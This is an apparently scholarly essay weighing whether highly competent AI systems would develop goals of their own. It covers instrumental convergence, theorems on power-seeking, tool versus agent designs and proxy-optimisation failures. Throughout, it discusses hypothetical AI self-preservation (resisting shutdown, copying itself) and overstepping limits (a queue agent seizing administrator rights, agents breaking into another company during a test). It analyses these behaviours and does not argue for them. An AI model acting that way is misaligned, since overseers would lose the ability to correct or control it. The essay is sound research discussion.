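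Some sceptics of AI risk doubt that an advanced machine would depart from its makers' intentions and still work superbly. They point out that ordinary software that departs from those intentions usually crashes, freezes or stops, and that a self-driving car that can't drive typically halts or hits something. But ordinary software has very few choices to make, so it has little opportunity to do the wrong thing well. Its failures are therefore poor evidence about a system that chooses its own means.

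### Why "set by people" is the wrong dividing line

The argument also faces the serious objection that people also set the tasks on which agents train. Developers choose a coding agent's exercises and the tests that mark them, just as engineers choose a recogniser's photographs. Fiddler AI even says that every AI technology has a mathematically well-defined goal. If people setting a task were enough to make it uninformative, nothing a trained agent did on it could be evidence about the agent's objectives. But the queue agent's attempt to gain administrator rights would clearly be evidence.

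Fiddler AI's statement is true only of the training objective, and the trained system may pursue something else. The pessimists whom Carlsmith answers expect strange drives to come from exactly the tasks that people set. There is also evidence that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. We therefore can't infer from who set the task whether a system has acquired objectives of its own.

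A better dividing line is how much people's choices leave for the system to decide in the situation being observed. A system's behaviour is useful evidence about its objectives when it selects actions based on their effects and different objectives would lead it to select different actions. The passport gate meets neither condition. A language model answering a question about smiley faces may meet the first, if it chooses its words for their effect on the reader, but it fails the second when kindness and a wish for approval would lead it to use the same words. The queue agent meets both when it finds that it could change the cutoff and no instruction covers the case.

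The difference is therefore one of degree, and it can change without further training. A language model with a password, a budget and a night without supervision makes more of the choices itself than the same model does when answering a single question. Even when an agent has a great deal of freedom, its behavior is weak evidence of its goals if every goal it might have would lead it to do the same thing.

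Sometimes the goals also belong to the person and the machine together. Jenner and Treutlein treat a system that only suggests plans, combined with the people who carry them out, as goal-directed. Suppose the queue agent may only make recommendations, which a manager must approve. If she reads them carefully and rejects the lower cutoff, she still sets much of the direction. If she approves 80 a day without reading them, she officially makes every choice, but the agent makes most of them in practice.

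An informative experiment therefore has to let a system choose freely when its assigned task and some other objective require different actions. Such an experiment is harder to design than a test of face recognition, because the researchers must first guess what the other objective might be. Even then, a system that recognised that it was being tested could behave as the researchers hoped.

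## The view that competence at hard tasks brings goal pursuit with it

Many writers who worry about AI think that success at very hard tasks is evidence of what a system would pursue, though they accept that a face recogniser's accuracy is almost no evidence of this. If a system could reliably do what nobody has managed before, they think we could predict some of what it would do along the way, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, even without knowing its ultimate goals.

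### Unpredictable ends and predictable means

This view rests on two claims that Bostrom named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. Such skill can serve any purpose, just as the same route-finding software can guide an ambulance or a getaway car. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

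Bostrom's claim is about skill at planning, so it doesn't depend on whether a truly intelligent being would see that counting grains of sand is pointless. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who doesn't care at all about pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), describes a reply by the philosophers Müller and Cannon. They accept the thesis for planning skill, but argue that only a machine with a richer intelligence, one that could reflect on its goals, would threaten humanity, and that such a machine would seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without coming to seek ethical coherence.

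The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that developers can't give a machine good ones. Bostrom added that a machine that cared only about calculating digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That was more plausible when people expected to write goals by hand. If Carlsmith is right that learning from human text shapes a model's motives, human-like goals may now be easier to produce than simple ones.

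Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), describing these goals as drives that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk the same year, with a transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a chess-playing robot that would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it couldn't play chess while switched off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, because more resources would help it play.

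Bostrom lists five such goals and gives exceptions to them, which people who cite the thesis often leave out.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working towards its final goal | Copies of the agent can carry on the work |
| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with other goals would work for those instead | Others will make deals only with an agent that has visibly changed its goals |
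| Becoming more intelligent | Better decisions make success more likely | The agent can get reliable expert advice |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than the result is worth |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computers serve almost any purpose | Resources are expensive to acquire, or rivals already hold them |

Together, the two theses imply that an agent's means are easier to predict than its ends. If we know only that a machine is a superb planner, we can't tell whether its final goal is to cure cancer, win at chess or count sand. With any of these goals, though, it would probably have some use for more computers and some reason to stay switched on.

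Modest goals may not remove the problem. Bostrom imagines a utility maximiser that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it has miscounted, so it keeps checking as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. It may also acquire more resources to check with. This example requires an agent very close to a perfect maximiser, and a less exacting one would presumably stop after one or two recounts.

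### Why a chess program is not a chess robot

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that Omohundro's chess robot makes no sense. A chess program searches among moves on a board, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power lets it look further ahead, but stopping someone from unplugging it is never among the moves it considers.

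This is correct about chess programs, and it is a good reason not to expect self-protection from a narrow system, however strong it becomes. But Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. He later shortened his argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are off, you should try to stay on. The robot's reason to protect itself therefore comes from the assumption that it has a goal in the world, not from its skill at chess.

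So the view needs a reason to think that competence brings such goals with it. Chess doesn't seem to provide one, because a program can play superbly by considering only the board, but many other tasks require a system to consider more than that.

### The argument from difficulty

Jenner and Treutlein made difficulty central in their reply to Grace. Grace had suggested that AI systems could be useful and commercially competitive while only weakly pursuing outcomes, without inventing strange ways to bring them about. Jenner and Treutlein agree that this could work for driving a car from one place to another. They think it fails for objectives that all of humanity is currently unable to achieve. Their argument has four steps:

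1. People want some things that are extremely hard to achieve, such as preventing all diseases, and will build AI systems to achieve them.
2. A system that reliably achieves what nobody can achieve now must find new routes to it, almost by definition.
3. Most of those routes include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.
4. Safe routes should exist too, but nobody yet knows how to make a system keep to them when the objective is hard enough.

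Competition can make an objective harder. Jenner and Treutlein give the example of a political party that uses AI to place advertisements. Winning an election this way may not require anything dangerous. But if the other party has an equally good system, the first party's AI has to beat it, and each side has a reason to want a more capable system.

The airport agent from the previous section shows why difficulty might matter. If managers ask it to shorten one queue, it can recommend opening another lane. If they ask it to ensure that nobody in the country ever waits more than two minutes, it will need influence over flight times, staffing and security rules at dozens of airports. It could ask for that influence openly, and the managers could refuse, but almost any plan that worked would require somebody to have that influence.

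The second step of the argument is hard to deny, but the third is less secure. A proof of an unsolved conjecture is also a route that nobody has found, and it may consist entirely of mathematics. Some tasks are hard because they need better thinking, and others are hard because people, institutions or physical obstacles stand in the way. The argument is much stronger for the second kind of task. Preventing all diseases involves both, since someone has to discover the treatments and then test, manufacture and distribute them.

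Even when most ways of completing a hard task involve gaining resources and influence, a system need not choose one of them. It might search first among methods that people already use, or its training might have penalised manipulation heavily. Jenner and Treutlein make a related claim that any objective hard enough to make the world permanently safe from dangerous AI would by default lead to catastrophic plans, but they acknowledge that this claim rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

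### How training could produce something like wanting

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how training could produce a system that pursues outcomes even if nobody designed it to. Training strengthens whatever led to success. A fixed routine may be enough for an easy task, but the first attempt at a hard one usually fails, so success tends to come from noticing the failure, looking for a way round it and trying again. A system trained on many hard tasks will therefore behave as though it wants to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" to describe this behaviour and don't claim that the machine feels anything.

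Bales and colleagues describe a similar argument by Carlsmith, who thinks that pursuing goals is so useful for complex tasks that it might emerge in training without anyone intending it. They also note that Eric Drexler disagrees, because he thinks advanced AI can do without such goals.

The mechanism is plausible, and it explains why competence at very hard tasks might tell us more about a system's goals than competence at face recognition. Training often rewards a coding agent for overcoming obstacles, which it never does for a face recogniser.

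However, an agent can persist within a task without pursuing anything across tasks. It might try twenty ways to fix a bug and then accept shutdown as soon as the tests pass, because staying on would no longer help it fix the bug. To predict that it would resist shutdown at that point, we would need a reason to think it also cared about something beyond that fix, such as the next bug or the long-term health of the software.

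A time limit on an AI's goals offers less protection if the AI is powerful enough. Jenner and Treutlein argue that a goal spanning only a few years could be dangerous, because a sufficiently capable AI might be able to take over the world within a year. Their argument applies to systems far more powerful than a coding agent.

### Counting possible futures

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. They studied Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with states, actions and rules for where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward.

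Imagine an agent with two moves. Moving left switches it off for good, which is one end state. Moving right lets it choose between three others: painting, gardening and chess. If only the end state matters and we draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are on the right, so moving right is optimal for three quarters of the draws. With 99 end states on the right, moving right would be optimal for 99% of the draws.

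The draws need not be independent. Any four different rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 10, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and only six of these put the largest reward on the left. Turner and colleagues use "most" in roughly this sense, counting the ways of rearranging rewards among states. They prove that if the futures open to an agent after one move contain a relabelled copy of those open after another, then, under certain conditions, the first move is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the second. An agent that is off has only one future, so in many of these worlds staying on is optimal for most reward functions.

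They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. V* is the highest total reward an agent starting from s could collect, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent in the example has power 1/2 after moving left, since it can only get the off state's reward. After moving right it has power 3/4, since it can choose the highest of three such rewards, which is 3/4 on average.

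The theorem is about optimal policies, and trained networks are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues left the extension to learned policies for later work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that a similar result holds for systems that are not optimal, as long as their decisions are retargetable. This roughly means that changing a system's settings can switch its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. In their *Pac-Man* example, a ghost kills the player in one ending, and he survives to eat a cherry or an apple in the other two. If the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, surviving is best in four of the six possible orders.

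A procedure that ignores rewards and picks an ending at random also counts as retargetable, and it survives two-thirds of the time without any desire to live. The result shows which kinds of outcome are common across a procedure's possible settings, but we need further evidence to conclude that a system is trying to stay alive.

Developers also don't draw rewards at random. If we set the reward for switching off at 2 in the first example and draw the other three between 0 and 1, switching off is always optimal. A network trained on those rewards might still learn to avoid shutdown because, as Turner and Tadepalli note, it won't necessarily maximise them. But the theorems don't show how often that would happen.

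### How much power, and at what cost

The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in his criticism. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe run together three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

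Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, power might help an AI system achieve some of its goals, but the system might not seek it if doing so conflicted too much with its other goals.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem does not establish the third claim. In their sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve whatever goals it has, which might include saving whales. They conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but he finds little argument for this. An agent that wants to keep its options open might even have a reason to leave people in charge of their own affairs because, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued, disempowering them would leave it fewer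 agents to interact with.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine end states and there are still three on the right, then by the earlier calculation the best end state is in Dreamland three quarters of the time. Either designers can remove the danger by adding states, or a sensible agent would treat all nine as much the same. The second answer is surely better, but if an agent's choice doesn't depend on how many states we draw, counting them isn't a good guide to whether it would resist shutdown.

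Dreamland weakens Omohundro's argument less, because that argument starts from a particular goal and doesn't depend on counting possibilities. If a robot wants to play chess, it gains nothing from counting sheep, and the number of ways to count them doesn't change that.

Thorstad also objects that counting ignores where values come from. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives those two outcomes, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might have done doesn't make it more likely that he would have become a criminal. He thinks a superintelligent machine with decent, though imperfect, training might be similar. The objection works against counting, but the comparison assumes that training shapes a machine's values about as reliably as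 upbringing shapes a person's, which pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have slightly wrong goals, but he argues that a system that valued green tea a little too highly would not disempower humanity to get it. He also says that no known example of a trained system pursuing the wrong goal involves a goal nearly wrong enough to lead to that, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. As further evidence, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The answer helps show that the model understands the objection, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do, for the same reason as the answer about smiley faces.

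Thorstad's second claim, though, matters more than his third for predicting what a capable agent would pursue. An agent that delayed its own shutdown to finish a report would have an autonomous objective, even if humanity were in no danger. Thorstad says the second claim is harder to establish than the first, partly because it may be inaccurate to say that artificial agents have and optimise goals, but he aims most of his arguments at the third.

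A similar disagreement appeared in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had cited instrumental convergence as one reason to doubt that extremely powerful AI systems would have goals that kept them from destroying humanity. Svarc replied in *Defending Alignment* that the thesis doesn't specify how much power such systems would seek or what they would give up for it. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power isn't always in his interest. Svarc argues that, to support their conclusion, Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that seeking power would be a system's best option for a wide range of plausible goals, even if doing so destroyed humanity.

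Svarc also compares AI systems to nation-states, which have long-term goals and come into conflict, yet we don't assume that they will wipe everyone out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter one another because they are comparable in strength, whereas humans might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful machine.

They concede much of Svarc's point about convergence. They say they never meant the convergence argument as proof, and that it only has to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. They divide the risk into three parts: the chance that an AI system seeks power and self-preservation, the chance that people treat it very badly, and the chance of catastrophe if both happen. Multiplying invented values of 50%, 20% and 30% gives 3%. They include bad treatment because a system that people constantly replaced, exploited and frustrated would have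 stronger reasons to seize power. This argument is more specific and less fatalistic than the original thesis, since people can partly control how they treat AI systems.

Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge Gallow's finding that some traditional arguments for convergence may fail if we know nothing about a machine's goals. Bales and colleagues point out that his negative results assume desires drawn at random from all possible desires, whereas developers' intentions, training materials and technical limits will constrain the goals of real systems. Attempts to prove convergence by counting reward functions have the same problem. Whether a capable agent will seek power depends on which goals training tends to produce, and we can't learn that from either kind of calculation.

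## The view that competence can grow without goals of its own

The question of which goals a capable machine would have matters less if machines can become very capable without any. Some researchers think that people could still decide what an advanced AI is for, as they do with a face recogniser.

### A tidy house without a plan to tidy it

Grace imagines a house-tidying robot made from a huge number of if-then responses. For example, if its body is in the hallway, it moves north, and if its body is in the kitchen and its hands are by its legs, it raises its hands to its waist. The designers have chosen a movement for every state so that an ordinary house ends up tidy.

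She calls such a system a weak pseudo-agent. It makes an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. If the owners replaced the laundry basket with a hatch in the wall, we shouldn't expect the robot to work out what the hatch was for. A weak pseudo-agent is also under no pressure to become more coherent, meaning more consistent in how it ranks outcomes, unless some of its responses happen to change its other responses.

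How well this approach scales depends on the task. Suppose a house contains 20 objects, each in one of 10 places. If the right response to an object depends only on where that object is, 200 rules are enough. If it also depends on where all the other objects are, there are 10²⁰ arrangements, and nobody could supply a response for each. Tidying is mostly like the first case, since a sock on the floor belongs in the basket wherever the books are. Fixing a large program is closer to the second case. A system that does it well has to handle arrangements it has never seen, and one way to do that is to search for actions that lead to the desired result. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing something more like reflexes, but she said she didn't know, and that the systems of the time were not the ones people worried about.

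### Leaving out the last step

Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a simpler proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no goal that tricking the driver would serve, and the driver can take the route, ignore it or change the settings.

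Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can leave out the execution. Some people objected that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, recommend collecting it.

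Google Maps's programmers chose how it scores a route, but a trained network learns its own calculation, and it might have learned to present options in whatever way gets people to accept them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, repeats a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a tool's summary could leave out an important downside. Language models do keep Karnofsky's two steps separate, but a short program can join them, as coding agents show.

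### Services that end when the job does

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from what AI systems do for their users, with translation as his main example. A translation system turns one text into another, and then its task is finished. Superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would improve its translations, but training it for both quality and efficiency would push it to use that knowledge only for translating. Drexler therefore thinks that optimising a system hard for a bounded task constrains it, because computation spent on anything else is waste.

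In Drexler's account, general ability comes from having many services, including some that develop new ones. When a customer wants something new, existing systems interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, and build, test and monitor the result. The learning happens during development, so the finished product doesn't need to be able to learn. Drexler expects some of these products to be agents with bounded tasks. He sees little reason for anyone to build an agent that keeps rewriting itself, because the development services would already provide anything such an agent could.

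Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis against the usual worry about power-seeking. If any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, a highly intelligent system can serve one that is complete in an hour and needs no extra resources. This is a good argument that safe, superhuman services are possible, but it doesn't show that developers will build them. So far, developers have followed his division of labour among services only loosely. The same language model can now translate a letter, write a program and run as an agent, so its limits in each job come largely from its instructions and permissions.

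### A predictor with no stake in the answer

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system designed so that goals do not arise. They argue that dangerous agency needs intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goal-directedness. They would keep the intelligence, sharply limit the means, and try to eliminate the goal-directedness.

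They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program does, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained on log likelihood does not. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Suppose that a share q of some set of blurred photographs show smiles. If the classifier gives each of them a probability p of being a smile, its average score is

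q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is highest when p = q, so the best it can do is report the true frequency. If engineers make smiles count double, the first term becomes 2q log p and the best report becomes 2q / (1 + q). For photographs that show smiles half the time, the classifier would then report two thirds. Bengio and colleagues say that such a classifier has a preference, though it would still lack most of what makes an agent dangerous.

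Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories and weights each one by how well it explains the data and how briefly it can be stated. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. If one theory gives an action a 40% chance of disaster and an equally plausible theory gives it none, the system should report 20%. An ordinary network might settle on the second theory and report zero. Developers could use such a system to block another AI's actions when their estimated risk is too high.

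Carlsmith finds it reassuring that language models learn from human writing, but Bengio and colleagues see danger in it, because people sometimes deceive others and protect themselves, and a model that imitates people may do the same. They propose separating "someone claimed this" from "this is true" in the training data, so that the system treats human statements as evidence to explain.

A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), adds that the consequences of releasing a prediction must never affect training. If developers published a system's election forecasts and rewarded the ones that came true, it could learn to make forecasts that changed how people voted. Training on a fixed set of past records gives it no incentive to do this. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce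 a dangerous predictor. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training directly rewards that.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. The paper states what the labelling of the data must achieve but doesn't supply a finished method, and the proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Someone could also build an agent around the predictor by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carrying out the answers. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a more careful arrangement. A surrounding program receives the goal and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor forecasts what would follow. People could then read the assigned goal in the surrounding program, whereas any goals a trained agent has are somewhere in its parameters.

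### Whether users would choose a tool

Gwern argues that agents will replace tools even if tools are safer. One of his reasons is speed. If an AI takes 50 minutes to write a fix and an engineer takes 10 to review it, even an infinitely fast AI could only cut the total from 60 minutes to 10. Going faster would require removing the engineer. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, even clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Most customers would also rather be taken to their destination than get advice about a route.

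A system that chooses its own actions can also become more capable, because it can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, became about as strong as a professional by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only after it played against itself and tried positions that were not in the human games. Since an agent can choose to only give advice, as a tool does, the best agent is in principle at least as good as the best tool.

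The economic argument is persuasive, at least where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. The argument from ability provides less evidence about goals. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and these make a recogniser more accurate without giving it any aim beyond its output. AlphaGo explored freely during training, but the finished program only plays Go, which is an example of the separation Drexler describes between development and product.

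Grace answers the economic argument by pointing out that users also pay for predictability. Someone who can't say exactly what they want will be worse off with a machine that pursues their instructions relentlessly. She observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour a moderate level of agency, though probably more than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, which Grace wrote with two others in 2024, gives the example of a horse, which is useful and has some goals of its own, but would probably be worth less if it zealously optimised for something.

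Grace adds that agents have to compete with people who have good tools. An art-making agent would be far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than one in late 2022 using an image generator. She concedes that agents keep an advantage when work is rapid or every step has to take the final aim into account.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give a further reason to expect people to stay in charge. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without acting as a separate species. In slides on the paper, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slower process of people adopting and adapting to those products. A language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product, and testing the model doesn't show whether the editor is useful. If each stage takes time, people won't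 immediately hand decisions over to machines when AI becomes much more capable. But this argument is about how fast people delegate, and it would hold even if the systems had goals of their own.

### The predictions of 2022 and the agents of 2026

Grace wrote down what the world might look like if her objections were right, which makes it possible to check them.

She expected demand to be mostly for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which only transform an input. This expectation has held up worst. METR, which tests AI agents, measures how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that an agent completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, METR's estimate for Anthropic's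 Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the point beyond which it considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable. Companies are also buying agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling them up, compared with 27% a year earlier. Simple requests may still outnumber agents' jobs, but demand is shifting towards agents.

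She also expected that few systems would be at least as agentic as humans, and that those systems would be a small part of the economy. That may still be true. In McKinsey's survey, the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%, which fits the gap Narayanan describes between what models can do and what products achieve.

Her prediction that tools would do most large, important work, such as advanced science, looks right so far but may not hold. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

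Grace thought companies that wanted non-agentic systems would have no trouble making them. This is true of translators and image generators, but nobody knows yet whether it is true of a general predictor as capable as the best agents. Scientist AI, a proposal for such a predictor, is still largely a design.

Another prediction was that nobody would observe an incoherent AI making itself more coherent, and there seems to be no clear public case of one doing so. Grace had pointed out that such repairs can fail. Suppose a machine prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular.

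She expected people to choose tools where trust mattered and agents were not much better. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in September 2026. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, which suggests that unpredictability can delay an agent's release. But there is no sign that OpenAI intended to sell a tool instead.

The prediction that training would never produce an agent unexpectedly is the hardest to judge. Read literally, it has not been tested much, because developers now train agents on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Their actions surprised their developers, but OpenAI had deliberately built them as agents.

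The growth of agents counts against the expectation that AI would mostly remain a tool, but it doesn't show that the agents have goals of their own. METR's time horizon measures task competence, so an agent that worked for 16 hours on exactly what it was asked to do would score as well as one that also had other goals.

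## Whether a learned concept holds up when a system optimises for it

A system that has learned a good concept of what people value might use it to recognise or produce ordinary examples, or to search for whatever fits the concept best. A concept can be accurate enough for the first use and still fail badly in the second. Soon after Grace published her argument from faces, people began to disagree about which use was relevant.

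### The most face-like image

Soares accepted that an AI can work out what a face is, but said that if you ask it for the most face-like thing it can find, the result doesn't look very human. The usual way to run such a search is to take a network that scores images, nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. If Soares is right, the score will climb while the picture looks less and less like a face.

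One reply was that nobody makes faces this way. A face generator takes a list of random numbers as input, and the most likely list is all zeros. When someone fed zeros to StyleGAN2-ADA, a well-known generator, it produced an ordinary face.

That result is slightly weaker than it looks, because the most likely item in a collection can be very different from the typical ones. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, though nearly every real sequence contains dozens of tails. Similarly, the most probable essay under a language model may be one word repeated over and over. Generators make good faces because they sample, and sampling rarely produces extremes.

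Soares's defenders answered that an agent with a goal does look for extremes. Someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, rather than the most probable one, so their judgment of quality has to be reliable even for very unusual essays. On this view, an agent resembles a search for the images that score highest with the discriminator, the network that judges images, and its choices should depart further from what people meant as it considers more options.

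The mathematics of these networks gives some reason to expect trouble. If real photographs produce an image x with probability density p(x), and the generator produces it with density g(x), the best possible discriminator reports

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

When the generator matches the photographs perfectly, the formula gives one half for every face, so no face counts as more face-like than another. For an image that neither source produces, the formula gives 0/0. Training doesn't constrain the scores of such images, and any of them could have the highest score. In normal training, the generator sometimes finds a strange image that scores well, and the discriminator's next update lowers that score. One participant predicted that the generator would start to make strange, inhuman pictures if developers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, but nobody in the exchange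 reported trying this.

Jenner and Treutlein added that the face example shows only that AI can produce more of what already exists. There are no examples of superhuman performance to imitate, so the obvious way to get it is to search for whatever a judge scores highly. But they said that the image a face discriminator scores highest is not a face.

A system can also optimise for a learned concept while keeping its output realistic. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in small steps, and a classifier can steer each step towards a category while the model keeps the picture realistic. A defender of Grace's analogy suggested that an AI could produce plans in the same way. A critic answered that this method gives up some quality to keep the output typical, and that little is lost with faces because they are common in photographs. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every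 kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish faces. If he is right, the method would be least reliable for outcomes unlike anything in the past, which he thought included most good futures.

### Whether agents search against their own concepts

Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking by optimal policies, disputed the idea that an agent would seek whatever most strongly activates its learned concepts. People don't choose friends by finding whoever most excites the part of the brain that recognises potential friends. An image designed to excite our face-detecting circuits as much as possible would probably look bizarre, but we still recognise faces and care about the people who have them.

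Turner illustrates the point with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first the two children behave alike. As the second gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so he spends less time working and more time near the gym. The first child has no reason to exploit his mother's errors. He also has no reason to exploit his own, because a plan that fooled him into thinking he was working hard would not involve much work.

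Turner treats a value as a set of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations, rather than a score that the agent tries to raise. He therefore predicts that a capable agent that can reason about its own thinking will avoid plans likely to corrupt its judgement, and that many small flaws in its values will do little harm. He expects the opposite from an agent that aims for a high score from a judge, and thinks a clever enough one would exploit the judge even if its task were only to plant flowers.

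However, an agent can select for its own mistakes without wanting to. If it compares several equally good plans and picks the one that looks best, it will tend to pick one it overrates. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose the agent's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. On average, it will overrate the winner of three plans by about 0.8 points, the winner of 1,000 by 3.2 and the winner of a million by 4.9. Turner accepts that the curse exists but thinks it is mild for an agent that considers a few sensible plans. The figures support his view as long as very large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution.

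His argument also leaves out part of the problem, because he explicitly limits it to what motivates the trained agent and excludes the use of a judge in training. Developers usually train agents with some kind of judge, and training is a search for behaviour that the judge scores highly. An agent can therefore acquire habits that exploit the judge without ever thinking about it.

### When a small error stays small

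Grace thought that slightly wrong values would probably be tolerable. Jenner and Treutlein mention a mathematical guarantee that partly supports her. Let U(s) be the true value of a state of the world s, and let U′(s) be the value that a system assigns to it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s* is the state that is truly best and s′ is the state that the system rates highest, then

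U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

The first step holds because the system overrates s′ by at most ε, the second because it rates s′ at least as highly as s*, and the third because it underrates s* by at most ε. Optimising the wrong function therefore loses at most 2ε of value, however powerful the optimiser is. For example, suppose ε is 1 and the best state is worth 90, but the system rates it 89. The system might then choose a state worth 88 that it also rates 89, for a loss of 2.

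The guarantee requires the error to be small in every state. Suppose a system values all but one of a million states correctly. The remaining state is worth 0, but the system rates it at 100, while the best state is worth 90. The average error is only 0.0001 points, but a system that can reach any state will choose the worthless one and lose 90 points. The bound still holds, but ε is now 100, so it only limits the loss to 200.

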